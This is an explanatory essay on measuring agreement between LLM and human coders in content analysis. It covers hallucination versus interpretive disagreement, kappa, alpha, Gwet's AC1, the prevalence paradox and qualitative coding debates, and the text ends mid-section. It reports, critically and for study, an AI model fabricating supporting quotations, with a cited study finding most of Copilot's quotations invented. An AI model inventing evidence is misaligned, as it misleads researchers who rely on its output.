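# Hallucination or interpretive disagreement? What inter-rater reliability can show when AI outputs are graded against human coders

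## What can it mean when an AI and a human coder disagree?

Content analysis is a family of methods for turning texts into data. Researchers define a set of categories, and a reader assigns each passage of a newspaper article, speech or interview to one of them. The written definitions and rules form the codebook. Anyone who applies it is a coder, and in recent years the coder has often been a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots. To check whether a model codes well, researchers mostly compare its labels with a person's. AI developers do much the same when they test a model against gold labels, each of which is the single answer the test treats as correct for an item. Gold labels often come from human coders too.

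When an AI and a human coder assign different labels, the model may not have made a mistake, and if it did, the mistake may not be a hallucination. People usually assume that the model is wrong, and "hallucination" has become a common name for such mistakes.

Suppose a researcher is coding interviews with patients for distrust of doctors. Under the codebook, "distrust" applies when a patient expresses doubt about a doctor's competence or motives, "no distrust" applies when a patient talks about a doctor without such doubt, and "not applicable" is only for passages that mention no doctor. One patient, asked about a change of tablets, says, "I suppose the doctor knows best." A human coder enters "no distrust". Three models code the same sentence. The first labels it "distrust", with the explanation that "I suppose" sounds like grudging compliance. The second labels it "not applicable", with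 the explanation that the patient gives no clear opinion. The third labels it "distrust" and cites a quotation, "I stopped believing him years ago", that the patient never said.

Each of these outputs is discordant with the human label, which means only that two coders gave different answers for the same item. A test with "no distrust" as its gold label would mark all of them wrong. But the grudging-compliance answer is a defensible reading, which is a label that the text and the codebook can justify, even if they can also justify another. "Not applicable" is a model error, an answer that the text and codebook can't justify, because the passage mentions a doctor. The invented quotation is also a model error, even though the label attached to it is defensible.

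When an AI and a human coder disagree, the model may be wrong, the human may be wrong, or both labels may be defensible. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) sets out these possibilities and points out that a comparison with human labels cannot tell them apart. Such a comparison shows only whether a model reproduces a particular set of labels.

Let *D* be the set of defensible labels for an item. For the patient's sentence, *D* contains "distrust" and "no distrust". If the model's label *m* differs from the human's label *h*, then either label, both, or neither may lie outside *D*. Even when *m* = *h*, both coders may be wrong in the same way. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) defines a similar set, the valid response set, which contains every response that is correct under at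 least one reasonable interpretation of the instructions. Using a single gold label treats that set as having one member, whatever its real size. Whoever decides what belongs in *D* is also a reader with a codebook, like the coders.

### Hallucination needs a source text

"Hallucination" entered the field through machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers then used it for any part of a summary that the input document did not support, even if it was true, and later writers extended it to false statements in general. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces this history and shows that whether an output counts as a hallucination can depend on the definition used. For example, a model might be given a passage that puts Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, be asked where Holmes lives, and answer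 that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call that answer a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher testing general knowledge might not, because it is true.

Their proposal is to make evaluators name the reference. An evaluator fixes a reference world *W* (a document, a database, the facts at large), the part of it that the model can see, and a policy *P* for settling conflicts between sources. The evaluator then splits the output *y* into separate claims, *C*(*y*), and a truth function *T* marks each claim as true, false or unknown. For an input *x*, the output hallucinates if and only if at least one claim is false:

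∃ *c* ∈ *C*(*y*) such that *T*(*x*, *c*) = false, given *W* and *P*.

When interviews are coded, the natural reference is the transcript, and a hallucination is an output asserting content that the transcript does not contain or support. This definition is slightly wider than the formula, which would class a claim that is neither supported nor contradicted as "unknown". Both definitions count an invented quotation as a hallucination, because a complete transcript settles what the patient said and a claim that the patient said something else is false. Other cases can be borderline. Reiter's *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* gives the example of a basketball report whose readers disagreed about what "frontcourt" covers.

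A factual error is different from a hallucination. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example in which the input lists 2001 as the year of Google's founding and the model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful to the input. Conversely, if a patient claims that antibiotics cure colds and the model summarizes the claim faithfully, the summary repeats a medical error without hallucinating anything. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes the same distinction: hallucination can be judged using only the evidence that the model was supposed to use, whereas judging factuality requires an outside authority.

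Many coding errors involve no invention. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025) compares an LLM's marking of disease names in medical texts with gold annotations. The model omitted many of the most common disease mentions, including some that specify a gene, and misclassified others. The hypothetical "not applicable" label is also an error of this kind, because the model misapplied a rule without making anything up.

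A category label alone usually cannot show that a model fabricated something. Two of the three imaginary models answered "distrust", and their labels look identical in a spreadsheet, although one model relied on the patient's actual words and the other on a sentence it invented. Some labels do assert content, such as "mentions surgery" for a text that mentions none, but even then the researcher cannot tell from the label alone whether the model invented an operation or misread a word. If the model also provides a quotation, a summary or a written rationale, the researcher can check it against the text.

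In *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*, Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025) gave Microsoft's Copilot five published sets of health research data in September 2024 and asked for themes with supporting quotations. They then searched the data for every quotation, whole and in parts. On average, 58% of Copilot's quotations were fabricated, against 15% in the articles that human researchers had published on the same data. The human figure may be inflated, because only 15 of the 54 interviews in one study were public, and a genuine quotation from the other 39 would have looked fabricated to anyone checking only the public data.

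De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, objects that the team behind the Copilot figure uploaded whole datasets and asked for every step of the analysis in one prompt. On one of the five datasets, seven of Copilot's eight quotations were fabricated. De Paoli ran the same material through GPT-4o one interview at a time and obtained 273 codes, each with a quotation. He reports that all of them link back to the data, and 20 also appear in the original researchers' article. Both models are old by now, and neither result is strong evidence about current fabrication rates. The contrast does suggest that fabrication depends on the procedure as well as the model. In both cases, researchers could detect fabrication only because the output included quotations they could search for in the data. *Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer* (2026) presents a tool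 that stores the supporting passage beside each label, so that researchers can audit the coding passage by passage.

Even checking a statement against the source can require interpretation. *Improving Quantized Model Performance in Qualitative Analysis with Multi-Pass Prompt Verification* (2026) counts a statement about an interview as hallucinated if its theme is absent from the transcript, if it is inconsistent with the transcript's meaning, or if a similarity search finds no supporting passage. Absence is reasonably easy to check, but inconsistency with meaning is harder because it depends on how the coder reads the passage. A coder who hears sincere deference in "I suppose the doctor knows best" could find the theme "distrust" inconsistent with the passage, and would then count a defensible reading as a hallucination.

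### Reliability, validity and the missing standard

Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent coding gives the same labels. Validity is the degree to which those labels capture what the researcher set out to measure. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, warn against taking agreement as evidence of validity, because coders can share a misunderstanding of the concept or follow the same poor instruction. Guerdan and colleagues describe an extreme case in which coders are told to mark a comment as derogatory if and only if it contains a word from a fixed list. The coders should all return the same labels, but if the list is bad, they will all make the same errors.

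Researchers sometimes knowingly give up detail to raise agreement between coders. One of the ten people Harvey and colleagues interviewed had coded trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Speakers interrupted each other constantly, so it was hard to say whether one exchange should count once or three times. To get more agreement, the interviewee's team coded longer stretches of text as single units. A remark repeated three times then counted only once, although repetition is part of how such remarks influence a listener.

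The communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, separates three kinds of evidence for reliability by the failures that each can catch.

- **Stability**: the same coder codes the same documents again. This catches a coder's own inconsistency over time.
- **Reproducibility**, which Krippendorff here calls replicability: different coders apply the same instructions independently. This catches individual inconsistency and also differences in how coders interpret the documents or the instructions.
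- **Accuracy**: someone compares the labels with a trusted standard. This catches all of the above and also a bias that the coders share.

Evidence of accuracy is the strongest, but trusted standards are rare, and if one already covers every document, there is little reason to code them. Krippendorff therefore settles on reproducibility. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) do the same in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, calling it arguably the strongest kind of reliability that researchers can feasibly test. Coefficients such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, which correct agreement for chance, measure reproducibility, the middle level.

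Under this scheme, running one model twice on the same interviews tests only stability, since a model can make the same mistake every time. Comparing a model with a human coder tests reproducibility. It tests accuracy only if there is good reason to trust the human labels as the standard, and calling them "gold" does not provide one.

Stability should be tested more often. Harvey and colleagues cite a survey of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers, of which 56 reported having the same annotators label the same items twice. A retest might help explain a disagreement between human and model. If the human coder returns to the patient's sentence a month later and enters "distrust", the first answer may have been a slip, or the coder may have been wavering. If human and model each repeat their original answers, random error becomes less likely and a settled difference in reading more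 likely, though a settled misreading would produce the same pattern.

### Where a second defensible reading comes from

A term can be ambiguous, vague or both. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, define ambiguity as having several discrete meanings. For example, "harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. A vague term has one meaning with a fuzzy boundary. Everyone knows what "tall" means, but there is no exact height at which it starts. "Harmful" is also vague, because even after a reader settles on emotional harm, some cases will be borderline.

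The patient's sentence is ambiguous. "I suppose the doctor knows best" can be sincere deference or resigned irony, and the transcript doesn't record the tone of voice that might have settled which. The codebook, by contrast, is vague. Two coders may both detect slight reluctance and still disagree about whether it counts as "expresses doubt". A stricter rule, such as coding distrust only when the patient states a doubt outright, would remove the vagueness. The ambiguity would also no longer affect the label, which would be "no distrust" on either reading. But the study would then miss every patient who expresses distrust only through irony, so the rule might make the coding more reliable but less valid.

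Differences between readers also cause disagreement, and they interact with the other two causes. Guerdan and colleagues ask whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may read "Cheesehead" as an affectionate name for a Green Bay Packers fan, while a Dutch reader may take it as a slur from the Second World War. The word is ambiguous, and each reader's background determines which meaning comes to mind. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, sorts the causes into data, task and annotator factors and notes that they interact.

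Only some differences between readers belong in *D*. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) studied a task in which coders judge whether one sentence follows from another. It traced some disagreements to uncertain sentence meaning and others to annotators' biases and quirks of the task. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (Jayaweera and Dorr, 2025) builds on that taxonomy and sorts the differences between readers further. Some coders accept a small, plausible addition that the first sentence leaves unstated, while stricter coders reject it, and the paper treats this as real variation in interpretation. Other coders judge that a sentence follows mainly because it repeats the same words, even where the meanings conflict, which looks more like error.

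The cause of a disagreement matters because different causes need different fixes. Harvey and colleagues distinguish coders who ignore instructions, incomplete instructions, texts with too little information, judgments that rest on personal values, and coders who are unsuited to the task, such as an AI supplying ratings in a study of what people prefer. More training can help a careless coder, but it can't supply the tone of voice missing from a transcript. Harvey and colleagues also cite a study of annotation managers who treated low agreement as proof of bad work and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, when such widespread disagreement was more likely due to a fault in the task.

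Jayaweera and Dorr found no established method for separating disagreements caused by ambiguous text from those caused by loose guidelines or by the annotators themselves. Coders can also choose the same label for different reasons. Two coders may both enter "distrust" for the patient, one because they hear sarcasm about the doctor's competence and the other because they hear suspicion about the doctor's motives, and the data will show perfect agreement.

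## What do kappa and alpha measure?

Two coders can agree often without reading the texts. If each answers "no" to a randomly chosen 90% of passages and "yes" to the rest, they will agree on about 82% of all passages. Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are both meant to discount this chance agreement.

Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 for two coders who sort the same items into the same categories:

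κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the observed agreement, the share of items to which both coders give the same label. *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance if each coder kept their own label frequencies but assigned the labels at random. It is the share of items that coder A puts in category *k* (*a*ₖ) times coder B's share (*b*ₖ), summed over all categories: *P*ₑ = Σ *a*ₖ*b*ₖ. The top of the fraction is the agreement beyond chance, and the bottom is the most that was possible. Kappa is 1 when the coders always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

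Alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

With two coders and unordered (nominal) categories, *D*ₒ is the share of items on which they disagree. For *D*ₑ, put all the labels from both coders into one pool and draw two without replacement. *D*ₑ is the probability that the two differ. If the pool holds *n* labels, *n*ₖ of them for category *k*, then

*D*ₑ = 1 − Σ *n*ₖ(*n*ₖ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

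Alpha differs from kappa mainly in calculating its chance term from all coders' labels pooled together, rather than from how often each coder uses each label. Pooling also lets alpha handle more than two coders and missing labels. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through an example with four observers, twelve items and seven missing labels. Each label counts once through its pairs with other labels for the same item, so an item that only one observer labeled drops out.

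Suppose a human and a model each code 100 passages from the patient interviews, answering "yes" if the passage expresses distrust of doctors.

| | Model: yes | Model: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: yes | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Human: no | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 80 passages, so *P*ₒ = 0.80. Each says "yes" half the time, so *P*ₑ = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and κ = 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. For alpha, the pooled labels are 100 "yes" and 100 "no", so *D*ₒ is 0.20, *D*ₑ is 0.5025, and α is 0.602. The coefficients differ slightly because alpha assumes labels are drawn without replacement, and the difference shrinks as the sample grows.

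### When "yes" is rare

Now suppose that few patients express distrust. The human and the model still agree on 80 passages and still split the other 20 evenly.

| | Model: yes | Model: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: yes | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Human: no | 10 | 75 | 85 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

Chance agreement is now 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.745. The coders' agreement exceeds this by 0.055 out of a possible 0.255, so κ = 0.22. Alpha is also 0.22.

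This is the prevalence paradox, which Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described in 1990. Agreement can be high while kappa is low because most items belong to one category. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) illustrates it with two tables that both have 85% agreement but kappas of 0.70 and 0.32. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the paradox tends to appear once about 60% of items belong to one category, if the coders are equally good at recognizing both categories.

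Whether kappa is wrong here depends on what the researcher wants to know. *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (González-Prieto, Perez and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes agreement, how often coders give the same answer, from reliability, how consistently they tell different cases apart. The human and the model each found distrust in 15 passages, but only five of those passages were the same. They agree often, but they are barely consistent in telling distrust from its absence.

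Suppose another model answers "no" to all 100 passages, whatever they contain. It agrees with the human on 85 of them, more than the first model did, but its kappa is 0.

Cicchetti and Feinstein's remedy was to report agreement separately for each label. Agreement on a label is twice the number of items that both coders gave that label, divided by the total number of times the two coders used it. When distrust is rare, this gives 10/30, or 0.33, for "yes" and 150/170, or 0.88, for "no". In the balanced table both figures are 0.80. Two numbers are harder to put in an abstract than one, but they show which label has the lower agreement.

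Feinstein and Cicchetti's other paradox is that kappa can be higher when coders use the labels at different rates. Suppose distrust is still rare, but in all 20 disagreements the model's label is "yes" and the human's is "no". The model then labels 25 passages as distrust and the human labels five. Agreement is still 0.80, but kappa rises from 0.22 to 0.27 because coders with such different rates would agree less often by chance. Alpha stays at 0.22 because the pooled labels still include 30 "yes" and 170 "no".

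The same thing happens in real coding. González-Prieto and colleagues describe two researchers who screened 15 papers for a literature review. One accepted four, and the other accepted the same four plus five more. Kappa is 0.39 and alpha is 0.34. They also quote Krippendorff, who calls kappa "simply incommensurate" with questions about the reliability of data, which seems strong for a difference of this size. The gap can be larger when coders accept papers at very different rates.

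### Three language models and an average kappa of 0.118

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, had three small open models label medical chatbots' answers to simulated mental-health patients. The models were versions of Llama, Qwen and OLMo with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They labeled whether each answer advised the patient to manage symptoms at home ("Manage"), visit a clinic ("Visit"), or get a resource such as a lab test or specialist referral ("Resource"). The average kappa between pairs of models was 0.118.

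On Resource, nearly all the labels were "no", and every pair agreed on 96% to 98% of answers. Yet kappa was 0.000 for both pairs that included Llama, and 0.375 for OLMo and Qwen. The published figures are almost exactly consistent with Llama labelling practically no answers "yes", OLMo about 2.4% and Qwen about 3.8%. In that case, OLMo and Qwen agreed on "yes" for only about 1.2% of answers, so even the pair with the highest kappa agreed on a minority of the answers that either model had labelled "yes".

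Llama's labels on Manage also lowered the average. Llama answered "yes" to nearly every item and agreed with OLMo on only 31% of answers and with Qwen on 25%. Kappa was 0.000 there too, because a coder who gives every item the same label has a kappa of zero with any coder who varies, whether they agree on 97% of items or 25%. The average of 0.118 is therefore not typical of either the pairs that almost always agreed or the pairs that mostly disagreed. OLMo and Qwen agreed on 79% of the Manage labels and had a kappa of 0.480.

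These disagreements affected the study's results. On one set of chatbot answers, advice to visit a clinic was more common when the patient's question lacked detail according to OLMo's labels, but less common according to Qwen's. Liu and colleagues sensibly advise researchers to use several models as evaluators and publish the agreement between them. Their figures can't be used to judge current models, which are far more capable than the three in the study. The study also had no human labels to compare with the models' labels.

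### Partial credit for near misses

So far every disagreement has counted equally. That suits categories with no order, such as "distrust", "no distrust" and "not applicable". But on a scale from 1 to 5, 4 against 5 is a smaller disagreement than 1 against 5.

Weighted kappa, which Cohen added in 1968, gives each kind of disagreement a penalty *v*:

κ_w = 1 − Σ *v*ᵢⱼ*o*ᵢⱼ / Σ *v*ᵢⱼ*e*ᵢⱼ

Here *o*ᵢⱼ is the share of items that one coder put in category *i* and the other in *j*, and *e*ᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. If every disagreement has a penalty of 1, the result is ordinary kappa. Two other common penalties are the distance between the categories (linear weights) and its square (quadratic weights).

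The choice of weights changes kappa considerably in the data that Landis and Koch (1977) used in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. Two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, sorted 149 Winnipeg patients into certain, probable, possible and doubtful cases of multiple sclerosis. They agreed on 64 patients, or 43%, and were one step apart on another 64. Ordinary kappa is 0.21. Linear weights raise it to 0.38 and quadratic weights to 0.52. One of the schemes that Landis and Koch considered counts neighboring classes as full agreement and gives 0.60. A researcher should therefore choose the weights before looking at the data, and a reader who isn't told the weights can learn little from a weighted kappa.

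Ordinal alpha also counts near misses less, but it takes the distances from the data. The distance between two ranks is the number of labels that fall between them, plus half the labels at each end, and the penalty is the square of that:

δ² = (*n*_c/2 + all labels between *c* and *k* + *n*ₖ/2)²

In Krippendorff's four-observer example, coders used rank 1 nine times, rank 2 thirteen times and rank 3 ten times. The distance from rank 1 to rank 3 is half the count for each of those two ranks plus the full count for rank 2, or 4.5 + 13 + 5 = 22.5. Two ranks are therefore far apart when many cases fall between them, and a rank that nobody used adds nothing to the distance. Alpha for the example is 0.743 when the labels are treated as unordered categories and 0.815 when they are treated as ranks.

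Cicchetti and Fleiss, in *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa*, found by simulation that the minimum number of cases needed for weighted kappa ranges from 20 to 100 and is higher for finer scales. An earlier estimate was 200.

### A different model of chance

Kappa's chance term is calculated as if coders could have assigned all their labels at random. The statistician Kilem Gwet thinks this is wrong. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) models coders as using the right category when they recognize it and guessing when they don't, so only guesses can produce chance agreement.

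If at least one of two coders guesses between two labels, they will agree half the time. The harder problem is to find out how often anyone guessed. Gwet's answer is to look at how evenly the labels are spread, because pure guessing would produce an even split. If π is the average share of "yes" labels, he estimates the probability of guessing as 4π(1 − π), which is 1 at an even split and 0 when everything falls in one category. Half of that is the chance agreement:

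*P*ₑ = 2π(1 − π)

Gwet's AC1 uses kappa's formula but calculates chance agreement, *P*ₑ, as Σ πₖ(1 − πₖ) / (*q* − 1), where *q* is the number of categories. As a category becomes rare, chance agreement rises in kappa and falls in AC1.

| | Balanced | "Yes" is rare |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
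| Agreement on "yes" | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Agreement on "no" | 0.80 | 0.88 |

Gwet tested AC1 by simulating two coders who each guessed 5% of the time, with 95% of cases in one category. Kappa came out 32% to 39% too low, and AC1 was within 1% of the true value. But the simulated coders followed Gwet's model exactly. They were always right when they weren't guessing, and their guesses were spread evenly across the categories. Real coders can go wrong in other ways. The model that answers "no" to all 100 passages gets an AC1 of 0.83 against a human who found distrust in 15. Gwet's own example of the paradox has a similar problem. Two raters agree on 118 of 125 cases but never on a negative one, and kappa is about −0.02 while AC1 is 0.94. It would be odd to call their reliability near-perfect if the study was about negative cases.

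Researchers still disagree about which coefficients are too strict. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024) rank 23 of them in *Liberal-Conservative Hierarchies of Intercoder Reliability Estimators*. Raw agreement is at or near the lenient end, and AC1 is fairly lenient. Kappa and alpha are stricter, and an older measure by Goodman and Kruskal is the strictest. With two categories, a large sample and a nearly even split, kappa, alpha and AC1 are practically the same, so the dispute is mostly about skewed data.

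Zhao and colleagues object to kappa and alpha because, they argue, the chance terms only make sense if coders deliberately code at random as much as they can, which nobody does. They also cite a 2022 experiment with 384 reconstructed coding sessions and a known standard. Raw agreement predicted true reliability much better than kappa or alpha did (0.841 against 0.312, on a scale like a squared correlation). The two coefficients also tended to subtract more for chance in sessions with less chance agreement.

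Krippendorff replies to such arguments that raw agreement is "simply uninterpretable as a measure of reliability" without reference to chance and to the variation in the data. The lazy model supports his view. The experiment is evidence for the opposing view, but its "true reliability" closely tracked the share of items coded correctly, and that target probably favors raw agreement. A researcher who needs coders to find a few rare passages has a different target.

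Zhao and colleagues recommend choosing two or more coefficients to suit the situation, rather than treating AC1 as the solution. They suspect that AC1 is becoming popular partly because it gives high numbers, and they warn equally against treating a low number as a sign of rigor. With two coders and two labels, a simpler option is to print the four counts so that readers can compute any coefficient themselves.

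### Cut-offs and confidence intervals

Researchers usually want to know whether a coefficient is high enough. The most familiar scale is Landis and Koch's, which labels a kappa below 0 "poor", up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch offered these divisions as benchmarks for discussing the two neurologists in their example, and in the same sentence called them "clearly arbitrary".

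Krippendorff sets stricter cut-offs, asking for an alpha of at least 0.80 and allowing tentative conclusions from 0.667. *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) traces the 0.80 to a remark in his 1980 textbook that correlations between hand-coded variables tend to be insignificant when reliability is lower. Computational linguists then applied the number to kappa and to labels used for training classifiers. Reidsma and Carletta simulated this training. When coders' mistakes were random, a classifier could learn well from labels with a low kappa. When coders overused one label, the classifier learned to overuse it too and scored well against test labels with the same bias. If the real pattern was weak, this could happen even with a kappa above 0.80.

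A cut-off for one coefficient doesn't carry over to another. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using Landis and Koch's labels for AC1. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* reports one pair of clinicians whose diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757. On Landis and Koch's scale, the same ratings show "moderate" agreement by kappa and "substantial" agreement by AC1.

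Any coefficient from a sample of texts is also only an estimate. For the balanced table, the standard large-sample formula gives a 95% confidence interval for kappa of about 0.44 to 0.76. When distrust is rare, only a handful of the hundred passages contain it, and the interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.46. That range covers four of Landis and Koch's labels, from "poor" to "moderate". With very small samples, the formula underestimates the variance of kappa. In Gwet's simulation with 20 cases, its estimate was about a fifth of the actual variance.

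Researchers usually get an interval for alpha by bootstrapping, which means recomputing it on many random resamples of the data. The online guide *Inter-Coder Agreement* gives an example with an alpha of 0.634 and an interval from 0.618 to 0.650. The whole interval is below the 0.667 standard, so the shortfall is unlikely to be due to which texts the coders happened to see. If the interval had run from 0.55 to 0.72, it would be unclear whether the coding met the standard.

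These intervals reflect the uncertainty from sampling texts but treat the coders as fixed. If one human and one model code 10,000 passages, the interval around kappa will be very narrow, but it won't show how well the model would have agreed with a different human.

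## How do content analysts and AI evaluators each treat disagreement?

A content analyst who finds that two coders often disagree usually suspects the codebook first, because the analyst is using the coders to test a set of written rules. An AI evaluator is testing the model itself as a coder, and usually concludes that the model is poor if it often disagrees with gold labels.

### How content analysts use disagreement

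The usual procedure in content analysis runs as follows:

1. Draft a codebook that defines each category and gives rules for hard cases.
2. Pilot it on a small sample and discuss the problems.
3. Have at least two coders label a new sample without consulting each other.
4. Measure their agreement with a coefficient such as alpha.
5. Read the passages they disagreed on and work out why.
6. Revise the codebook or retrain the coders.
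7. Test the revised codebook on texts that nobody has discussed.

The last step needs fresh texts because coders who have argued about a passage tend to agree on it afterwards, even if the new rules are no clearer.

*Exploring the Potential of Human-LLM Synergy in Advancing Qualitative Analysis* (Meng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail how two coders refined a codebook. A chatbot interviewed 1,002 people about Avery, a fictional character with symptoms of depression, and the coders coded the answers for seven kinds of stigma, such as fear and anger. After piloting the codebook on 70 messages, they coded 700 messages in six batches, discussing the codebook and adding rules, definitions and keywords as they went. Kappa was 0.55 and 0.53 for the first two batches, then 0.66, 0.79, 0.76 and 0.72. They then used the final codebook to code five larger batches, with kappas between 0.66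 and 0.74. Overall kappa was 0.71, but it was only 0.36 for lack of pity, a code that applied to just 42 of 4,145 messages. The prevalence paradox may partly explain that low kappa.

Krippendorff counts agreement as evidence of reliability only if coders work from the written instructions alone, do not discuss the task, and could be freely replaced by other people with similar qualifications. He warns that agreement will be misleadingly high if the coders are close acquaintances, have had thorough but undocumented training, or settle their doubts by consensus. Such coders know things that a newcomer could not learn from the codebook. He also thinks that two coders may be too few, since the coders should be as varied as the people who will have to understand the results.

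An LLM can be much like that newcomer. Meng and colleagues gave GPT-4 their written codebook and noted that the human coders had also relied on discussions and spoken guidance, which the model never received. If a model disagrees with the team, it may be because the team never wrote down one of its rules.

Ganji, Orand and McDonald (2018) suggest in *Ease on Down the Code* that coders record how certain they are of each label, to help trace disagreements to their causes. Two confident coders who disagree probably have different rules in mind, while two hesitant ones may be stuck on an ambiguous passage. Finding the cause can take a long time. One team they cite, with coders in different countries, needed ten rounds of coding over a year.

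### Random and systematic disagreement

Krippendorff's *Systematic and Random Disagreement and the Reliability of Nominal Data* (2008) divides disagreement into two kinds, random and systematic. Most reliability measures do not distinguish them, so he proposes measures of each to use alongside alpha. Random disagreement comes from unstructured mistakes. *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement* (Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of hitting the wrong key and confusing two cells in a spreadsheet. Systematic disagreement arises when coders interpret or apply the same rules in consistently different ways.

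Alpha was 0.22 in two of the earlier examples about distrust of doctors. The 20 disagreements were evenly split in one, and the model answered "yes" in all 20 in the other. The one-sided pattern looks systematic, as if the model had a lower threshold for coding distrust. The even split looks more random, but it could also come from two systematic differences that cancel out in the totals. For example, the model might always code irony as distrust and always miss patients who show distrust by changing the subject. The analyst has to read the 20 passages to find out.

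Checking the labels again should catch many random slips. A systematic difference calls for clearer instructions, or at least a decision about whose interpretation the study will use. Baden and colleagues claim that errors by computational tools are always structured. This is a little too strong for LLMs, whose answers can change between runs, but a misreading that recurs on every run is systematic.

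Krippendorff treats both kinds of disagreement as obstacles to reliable data. Baden and colleagues argue that some disagreement is valid because it reflects a real property of the text. A text may give too little information to settle the label, or it may carry several meanings at once. Sometimes coders understand a text in the same way, but two categories in the codebook fit it. For example, a patient might say that doctors prescribe whatever the drug companies pay them to. If coders must choose between "distrust of doctors" and "distrust of industry", they could choose different labels even though they agree on what the patient meant.

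Baden and colleagues expect valid disagreement to recur when new coders read the same text. They object to narrowing the rules until coders agree, or dropping the category as unreliable, because either step loses information about the text. Artstein (2017) similarly recommends using agreement studies to explore patterns in the data, not just to accept or reject an annotation scheme.

### The case against requiring agreement

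Many qualitative researchers think agreement is the wrong test for their work. In inductive coding, the researcher starts without a codebook and develops categories while reading. Chen, Lotsos and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Computational Method for Measuring “Open Codes” in Qualitative Analysis* that agreement scores do not suit inductive coding because the scores assume a correct answer, and inductive coding does not aim for one. Their argument draws on McDonald and colleagues (2019) and on work about thematic analysis, a method associated with the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke.

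Suppose a researcher has spent a year on a hospital ward. She reads "I suppose the doctor knows best" and recognizes a phrase that patients there use when they have given up arguing. A second coder, hired for a week, interprets it as deference. The disagreement is weak evidence against her reading, because the second coder lacks the knowledge behind it. She could train the second coder to give the same label, but their agreement would show only that the training had worked. If she had to reach agreement without such training, she would probably fall back on categories that anyone could spot, and the study would lose the reading that took her a year to learn.

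Interpretive researchers may still want several coders, but for the variety of codes they produce. Chen and colleagues combine all the coders' codes into one pool and calculate how much of it each coder covers, how far the coders overlap, and which codes only one coder found. These unique codes raise a coder's "novelty" score. The measures can still show when codes don't fit the data. When a model coded an unrelated conversation, it covered only 36% of the pool, and its divergence from the other coders rose from about 65% to 76%.

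*Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study of medical education transcripts in which 31% of the inductive codes GPT-4 proposed matched human ones. The study's researchers judged another 26% to be reasonable alternatives and 42% to be unreasonable. A score based on exact matching would not have distinguished between these two groups.

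The main reply is that other people need to be able to check the coding. A reader can apply a written rule to the same transcripts and see whether the labels match, but can't check what a researcher learned from a year on a ward. Krippendorff argues that when data are unreliable, scholars, critics and the people affected by a study can't interpret its findings or build on them. O'Connor and Joffe, in a 2020 review of the debate, list transparency among the benefits of testing agreement, along with the discussion it prompts within a research team.

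The value of an agreement test depends largely on what the study reports. If it reports that 37% of patients expressed distrust, readers will assume that another competent coder would get a similar figure, and an agreement test checks that assumption. An essay about what deference sounds like on one ward doesn't imply that others would reach the same interpretation, and readers can judge it by its quotations and arguments. When researchers give an LLM a fixed codebook and thousands of texts, they usually want counts, so the interpretive objection has less force. It still applies to the writing of the codebook, when someone had to decide what would count as distrust.

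### How AI evaluators score disagreement

AI evaluators also start with human labels, but they usually merge them into a single gold label for each item, by majority vote or by asking a senior person to decide. They then compare the model's label *m*ᵢ with the gold label *g*ᵢ on each of *N* items:

accuracy = (number of items where *m*ᵢ = *g*ᵢ) / *N*

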